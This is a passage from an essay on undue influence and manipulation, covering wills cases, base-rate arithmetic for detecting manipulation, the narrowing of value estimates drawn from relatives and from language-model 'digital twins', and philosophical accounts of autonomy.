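The family officially has to prove its case, although a confidential relationship can shift the burden to the person who inherits. Courts may also ask whether the will is "unnatural", which often means it leaves property to someone other than close family.

In *Gaines v. Frawley*, a 1987 Texas case, a woman had left everything to the man she had lived with for five years and nothing to her adult sons. She had emphysema, which her doctor thought could have affected her thinking. The couple drank heavily and argued often, and her sons said she feared the man's temper. But she saw her sons frequently, and the court cited no evidence that her partner had chosen the lawyer, kept her from getting advice or controlled her money. The court upheld a jury's finding of undue influence, partly because the will excluded sons she got on well with.

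Leslie contrasts this with *Rechtzigel*, a 1986 Minnesota case in which a father left nearly everything to his daughter rather than his son. He was confused about what he owned, and someone else was already managing his affairs. Two earlier wills had treated the children equally. The daughter hired her own lawyer, essentially dictated the main clause and drove her father to the signing. The court upheld this will, noting that the son had once bought a farm from his father very cheaply, so the two children would end up with roughly equal shares.

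Leslie argues that judges say they are looking for the dead person's intentions but often enforce a duty to provide for family. The law professor Ray Madoff made a similar criticism in *Unmasking Undue Influence* (1997). Leslie objects that the reasoning in *Gaines* was circular, because the court treated the will's unusual contents as proof that the woman would not have written it freely.

Both courts were reviewing earlier decisions, by a jury in Texas and a probate judge in Minnesota, so part of the contrast may come from appeal judges' reluctance to overturn such findings. Leslie also gives evidence from 160 cases reported between 1985 and 1989. Courts found undue influence in 18 of 70 cases (26 per cent) when the dispute was between relatives equally close to the dead person, compared with 18 of 36 (50 per cent) when family members had lost out to non-relatives.

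We would expect these percentages if judges favour families, but also if outsiders manipulate people more often than relatives do. Individual cases make the first explanation more plausible. In an Iowa case, a woman left her estate to a companion and her lawyer instead of her father, who she believed had ruined her life by drinking and beating her. The court still found the will invalid. People who cut off their families may have a good reason, and the family has a motive not to mention it.

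Mary Louise Fellows, another law professor, defends the presumption that people want to benefit their families. As Leslie presents the argument, courts can never be certain what a particular person wanted, so they should be guided by what they know most people want. Like the hospital rule that follows the majority, this presumption is wrong for people who wanted something else.

The better defence of undue influence law is that some people badly need its protection. In *Disbrow v. Boehmer*, a 1986 Missouri case, a son threatened to have his sister cut out of their mother's will. He then moved their mother from her nursing home to an undisclosed address, kept visitors away, wrote large cheques to himself and his family for her to sign, and hired the lawyer for her new wills. She made three, each more generous to him than the last, and the final one gave him and his wife 95 per cent. The courts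 rejected all three.

Some states have recently strengthened these protections. JD Supra's *After centuries of courtroom battles, states breathe new life into undue influence* describes a 2013 California law under which people who use undue influence in bad faith can owe twice the value of what they took.

*Disbrow* shows that the law can protect people without assuming that they want what their families expect. The most convincing evidence was the son's behavior, which would have been just as convincing from a stranger. Judges who were suspicious only of gifts to outsiders might have overlooked it.

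### Most people who differ have not been manipulated

Even if manipulation usually makes people's values differ from their relatives', most people whose values differ in this way may never have been manipulated. Suppose 20 people in a population of 1,000 have been manipulated, and an investigator flags everyone whose values differ sharply from their relatives'. If this flags 16 of the 20 manipulated people (80 per cent) and 49 of the other 980 (5 per cent), then 49 of the 65 people flagged were never manipulated.

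| | Manipulated | Never manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ sharply from relatives | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Do not differ sharply | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 people flagged, 49 (about three in four) were never manipulated. The investigator wrongly flags only 5 per cent of people who were not manipulated, but such people outnumber victims by 49 to 1.

An error rate of 5 per cent is not unusually high. If sisters' scores on Nora's questionnaire correlate at 0.6 and have a standard deviation of 2, about 5 per cent of pairs in which neither sister was manipulated will differ by more than 3.5 points.

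A flag still raises the chance that someone was manipulated from 2 per cent to 25 per cent, which may justify asking more questions but not taking away the person's freedom. That chance depends on how common manipulation is in the group under investigation. If 200 of the 1,000 had been manipulated, the same method would flag 160 of them and 40 of the others, so four in five of the people flagged would be victims.

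Nobody knows how many religious converts were manipulated, but the public tends to assume that many were. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey in which 43 per cent of New York residents agreed that changing from organised religion to a cult requires brainwashing. People can form opinions on very little information. Barker describes a 1979 survey of Washington residents that included a fictitious religious movement. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it.

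Evidence about the suspected manipulator can reduce false alarms. Suppose the investigator also checks whether someone has isolated each flagged person from friends and family, and this is true of 12 of the 16 victims and 5 of the 49 others. Of the 17 people who meet both conditions, 12, or 71 per cent, were manipulated. The stricter test misses 8 of the 20 victims instead of 4, so a court would have to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

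Isolation is also weaker evidence of manipulation in a religious commune than in a nursing home, because people may choose to live apart from their families. If 25 of the 49 had chosen to, only 12 of the 37 people who met both conditions, about a third, would be victims.

### Detecting a change and estimating what it replaced

An investigator can use a person's relatives to detect manipulation or to estimate what the person would have valued without it, and may succeed at one and fail at the other. The table gives invented scores for four women on Nora's questionnaire. The investigator flags any woman whose score differs from her sister's by more than 3.5 points.

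| Person | V(0) | V(1) | Sister's score | Manipulated? | Flagged? | Error if the sister's score is used as V(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 2 | 7 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Ruth | 10 | 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Clara | 9 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Maud | 2 | 2 | 7 | No | Yes | 5 |

The investigator is right that somebody manipulated Ruth, but Ruth had always been more independent than her sister, so giving her the sister's score would replace one wrong value with another. Nobody manipulated Maud, who has always differed from her family, so a court that "restored" her to a 7 would be replacing her own values.

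Clara's case is the hardest to notice because the influence made her more like her sister. No comparison with relatives will detect that kind of manipulation, and the family may welcome the result or may even have caused it, as the son did in *Disbrow*. In that case, the relatives who pressured someone to conform are also the ones whose values serve as the standard.

The two uses also need different evidence. To detect manipulation, an investigator needs to know how often people differ from their relatives with and without manipulation, and how common manipulation is. To estimate V(0), the investigator needs to know how closely the people who were swayed would otherwise have resembled their relatives. A survey of ordinary families can show how often people differ from their relatives without manipulation, but it can't show how closely the people who were swayed would have resembled theirs.

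When a court sets aside a will because of undue influence, it can easily treat that finding as if it also showed what the person would have chosen without the influence. An earlier will may then take effect. If there isn't one, the law divides the property by a fixed formula, usually among close family. Suppose the man in *Gaines* really had pressured his partner into leaving him everything. After five years together, she might still have left him half without that pressure. A finding of undue influence doesn't establish whether she would have, and the formula doesn't take that into account.

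The person's own earlier statements are a better guide where they exist. The mother in *Disbrow* had told a nursing home attendant that she loved both her children equally, and the father in *Rechtzigel* had signed two earlier wills that treated his children alike. Nora left no such statements. The gap between her 2 and Edith's 7 would be a good reason to find out what Nora had been watching and who made it. Once her guardian knows that the videos changed her, the gap is no longer needed as a warning, and Edith's 7 is still only an uncertain estimate of what Nora would have valued.

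## What an estimate from other people removes from the individual

Nora's sister Edith scored 7. If sisters' scores correlate at 0.6 and the population average is 5, the best guess for Nora is 6.2. The same calculation moves every estimate towards the average, so the estimates are least accurate for people who would have valued something unusual.

### Fewer unusual people

At that correlation, comparison people explain 36 per cent of the variance in V(0), and the other 64 per cent is specific to the individual. The estimates contain only the part that other people can predict, so their standard deviation is √0.36, or 0.6, times that of the true values.

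On Nora's questionnaire, where the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2 points, about 23 people in 1,000 would score above 9 without any influence, but fewer than one in 1,000 would have an estimate above 9. People whose V(0) is exactly 9 get an average estimate of 5 + 0.36 × 4, or about 6.4. A composite can't score above its highest member, but estimates also tend to be too close to the mean for people whose V(0) is well inside the range of everyone else's.

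The formula is correct on average. Among all the people with an estimate of 6.4, the average V(0) is 6.4, but the observer can't tell which of them would have scored 9. Stretching the estimates until they vary as much as the true values would raise the average squared error from 0.64 to 0.80, with V(0) measured in standard deviations, because many people would get extreme estimates when their true values aren't extreme.

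Language models that imitate particular people produce a similar narrowing. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its answers to new questions with the person's own, for 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The correlation averaged only 0.197, against 0.145 when the model was given just demographic facts. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that the answers of these "digital twins" varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also built their own twins from the German household survey that economists used to compare East and West. Their highest correlation, reached when the model was given hundreds of each person's other answers, was 0.59. This corresponds to about 35 per cent of the variance, almost the same as in the example.

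Average accuracy can hide this loss. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. Their digital twins scored 0.748, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. On Nora's questionnaire, guessing 5 for everybody would score about 0.84, and consulting a relative would score about 0.87. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes, from tests on personality questionnaires, that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

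### One old letter

Only evidence from the person can supply what the comparison leaves out. Suppose Edith had scored 6, half a standard deviation above average. The best guess for Nora's score would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations above average, or 5.6 points, with an error variance of 0.64.

Now suppose, contrary to Nora's story, that a cousin finds a letter she wrote before the videos, explaining why she left a choir that told its members how to vote. Someone trained to rate such letters puts it at 9, which is 2.0 standard deviations above average. One letter is a rough guide to a person, so suppose that its error variance is also 0.64. If the two errors are unconnected, the observer should weight each piece of evidence by the inverse of its error variance:

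(0.3/0.64 + 2.0/0.64) / (1/0.64 + 1/0.64) = 1.15.

The two estimates are equally reliable, so the combined estimate is halfway between them, which puts Nora at 7.3 points instead of 5.6. The error variance falls to 0.32, so the typical error falls from 1.6 points to 1.1. With a more reliable letter, one with an error variance of 0.16, the combined estimate would be 1.66, or 8.3 points.

If observers had one such letter for each person, their estimates would vary about 0.82 times as much as the true values, up from 0.6. People whose V(0) is 9 would get an average estimate of 7.7 instead of 6.4.

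Almost anything from before the influence can serve as a trace if it depended on what the person valued. Donations, old emails, holiday bookings and the minutes of a meeting where she voted alone might all qualify. The original is usually better than someone's description of it. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that all three of their models predicted more accurately from a full record of a person's earlier answers than from a written summary. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that models built from digital traces or years of public comments also do better than those given a short description.

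An interview with the person would also be a good source, if someone had held it before the manipulation. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park and colleagues, 2024) describes models based on interviews. In newer figures from Kinzinger and Hartmann, these models predicted people's answers 83 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own, against 74 per cent for models given only demographic facts.

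Interpreting a trace still requires knowledge of other people. A rater can turn the choir letter into a 9 only by knowing how people who write such letters tend to score. The rater should also not know Edith's score, because an error in the comparison could then affect how the rater reads the letter. A five-year-old letter shows what Nora valued then, so its error has to include whatever change the next five years would have brought even without manipulation.

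### Forged and missing traces

A manipulator who understood this arithmetic could forge a letter that read −2.0, which would bring the combined estimate down to −0.85, or 3.3 points. Nora's present score of 2 would then look like a small change. If the manipulator instead destroyed the real letter, the estimate would return to 5.6.

Deleting some letters can mislead an observer more than deleting all of them. If the movement deleted every message in which Nora argued with a group and kept those in which she praised one, the surviving messages would all be authentic but would together give a false picture. The movement might not have to do this secretly. It could ask new members to close their old accounts and throw out their diaries as part of a fresh start, and Nora might gladly agree.

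Copies that neither Nora nor the movement controls are therefore the most useful, such as a letter in the cousin's attic or an employer's backup from before the first video. An observer can also give a suspicious trace less weight instead of discarding it. If there is a one in four chance that the choir letter is a forgery that reveals nothing about Nora, the estimate is 0.75 × 1.15 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.94, which is 6.9 points instead of 7.3.

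### Why should a value she doesn't hold count?

Critics of patient predictors objected that a statistic about other people was never the patient's own reason. Even if the letter is authentic and the estimate is exactly right, Nora can object more strongly, because she rejects the value the estimate attributes to her. Philosophers discuss her objection as a question about autonomy, or self-government, and disagree about whether a value's origin affects whether it is a person's own.

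Harry Frankfurt thinks the origin of a desire doesn't matter. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) explains the view with Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who would take his drug whatever he thought about it but also wants to be moved by his desire for it. By endorsing the desire, he makes it his own. Frankfurt adds that a person's desires must fit together reasonably well. If they do, how the person came to have them "makes no difference" to moral responsibility (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). On this view, Nora's loyalty belongs to her if she wholeheartedly endorses it.

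One objection is that effective manipulation also changes what people endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that a manipulated person's judgements about her desires can be as tainted as the desires themselves. If we then test those judgements against higher-order ones, the same problem recurs at every level.

Frankfurt's defenders can answer that nobody chose the influences that formed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) grants that everything people do responds to circumstances beyond their control. Talbert adds an argument about blame, using Alfred Mele's example of a woman whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously hurts someone, the victim can reasonably blame her, because her ill will toward the victim is real,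 wherever it came from.

I find no easy way from that conclusion to Nora's savings, though: blame and authority are different things.

A guardian can hold Nora responsible for lying on the movement's behalf and still doubt that she should be free to give it everything she owns.

Other philosophers think that a desire's history matters. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions that John Christman set out in 1991 for a desire to be autonomous. First, the person did not resist the desire's development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Second, this was not because something inhibited her self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*,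 gives the example of a craving for cheesecake implanted by a hypnotist. The craving is not autonomous if learning where it came from would make the person feel that it was not hers.

To apply Christman's later test to Nora, someone would show her how the movement designed its videos and ask how she felt about her loyalty. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out that her answer would come from her present mind, which the videos shaped. Killmister defends Christman against this kind of objection, arguing that someone whom propaganda has partly changed can test the new values against her other beliefs. If it has changed everything, then either the new values now make up her self, or there must be a hidden true self that no society ever shaped, which few of Christman's critics believe in.

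Mele's own account puts less weight on what the person would say. As Killmister presents it, a value is not autonomous if four things are true:

- An outside force instilled it without engaging the person's ability to reflect and judge.
- She is practically unable to get rid of it.
- She did not arrange this herself.
- She has no other values, and had none earlier, that would support it, apart from values instilled in the same way.

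Killmister objects that these conditions also rule out much of a normal upbringing. Parents instil respect for evidence in children too young to judge it, and adults can't drop that respect at will. An adult who endorses it relies on the same early training to do so.

A condition for moral responsibility that Mele proposed in 2019 avoids most of this problem. It applies when manipulators suddenly and radically reverse a person's long-standing values without consent, and the person was responsible for those values. Young children have no such values, so the condition doesn't cover them. But it leaves Nora's case open, because she changed over two years rather than suddenly, and if her V(0) is 7, she may always have cared somewhat about loyalty. Mele also accepts that some implanted attitudes matter less. In his example, Phil believes that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly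 give him the opposite belief overnight, and the next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Most readers would still give him credit for it.

Even if V(1) lacks authority, V(0) may lack it too. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin for research. She later decides to stop but can't, so she no longer controls a craving that began with her own free choice. Nora's independence might likewise have been a habit she had tried for years to break.

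### Ann and Beth

Killmister also retells Mele's story of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann happily works long hours and has no outside interests, while Beth wants a rounded life and limits her hours. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly has her brain altered to give her Ann's values. Beth now works as much as Ann, and just as enthusiastically. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them.

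Suppose the university finds out, but no record of Beth's old values survives. A committee surveys 100 philosophers of her age, training and family circumstances and learns that, on average, they want to work 45 hours a week. It secretly arranges a second procedure that gives Beth this preference, although she had originally wanted to work 35 hours.

Unlike the dean, the committee means well. But the dean copied one colleague's values into Beth without asking her, and the committee did the same with the average of 100. Under Mele's four conditions, much depends on whether the survey happened to be right. If it had produced 35 hours, Beth's earlier values would have supported the new preference, so the fourth condition would not have been met. At 45 hours, her earlier wish for a rounded life counts against the new preference. The people whose values differ most from their colleagues' are therefore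 the most likely to be wronged again in the same way.

An accurate procedure would still raise the question of consent. *Instant Agents, Minutelings, and Radical Reversals* (Mele 2019) describes manipulators who give good people despicable values overnight, and despicable people good ones. Even when the new values are better, somebody else chose them.

The committee could instead tell Beth what the dean did, show her the survey and let her try shorter hours for a term. Her installed values would affect her decision, and she might never get back to 35. But she would be using her own judgement, which both procedures bypassed.

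Restoring many people from the same template would also make them alike. The videos left all six women in the first table with a score of 2. A procedure based on comparison people would move all six to 5. Hanne and Tess, whose V(0) is 0, would end up further from 0 than they are now.

### Is there one answer?

Beth did once want to work 35 hours. V(0) is harder to determine, because chance would have played a part in the years without the influence.

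Philosophers disagree even about the simple case of a coin that nobody tossed. David Lewis held that "if tossed, it would have landed heads" and "if tossed, it would have landed tails" are both false. Robert Stalnaker held that one of them is true, but that there may be no fact that settles which. On either view, even a perfect observer could not report how the coin would have landed.

Suppose Nora could live the past three years 100 times without the videos. In some histories she makes friends in a choir, and in others a quarrel at work makes her more eager to decide for herself. Her score ends at 5 in ten of them, 6 in twenty, 7 in forty, 8 in twenty and 9 in ten. The average is 7, but she scores 7 in fewer than half of the histories, and no letter or relative could show which one would have happened.

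She scores at least 5 in all 100 histories, so the videos lowered her score by at least 3 points however those years would have gone. Chance therefore weakens the claim that her V(0) is exactly 7 more than it weakens the claim that the videos changed her.

The average can also be a score she would not have had in any of her possible histories. If half of those histories ended at 3 and half at 9, the average would be 6.

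### Four uses of the same estimate

An estimate from other people carries the least risk when it is used only to prompt questions. If a guardian compares Nora's 2 with Edith's 7 and asks what Nora has been watching, a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation. The harm from false alarms matters because, in the example with 1,000 people, three out of four of those flagged had never been manipulated.

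An estimate from other people can do more harm when it is used as a starting point, mainly if the guardian stops there. The choir letter raised the estimate from 5.6 to 7.3, but only because somebody kept looking. A guardian who had already written 5.6 in a report might not have asked the cousin.

Such an estimate can also justify caution about irreversible decisions. Nora's V(0), whether it is 5.6 or 7.3, is far enough from 2 to support protecting most of her savings for now. But this caution burdens people whose present values are their own, because they must wait to do something they are entitled to do. It can also turn into pressure. The San Francisco conservatorships were temporary, yet three of the five converts had dropped their opposition in less than three weeks.

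Using the estimate as a target for changing Nora back is by far its riskiest use. With Edith's score at 7, the target would be 6.2, with a typical error of 1.6 points. There is about a one in ten chance that Nora's V(0) is below 4.1, in which case moving her to the target would leave her further from V(0) than she is now. If the people such movements win over would otherwise have scored 1.5 points lower than estimates based on their sisters, the chance is about one in three.

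Probably nobody would notice the mistake. If the procedure worked, Nora would defend her 6.2 as sincerely as she now defends her 2, even if she would never have reached 6.2 on her own.
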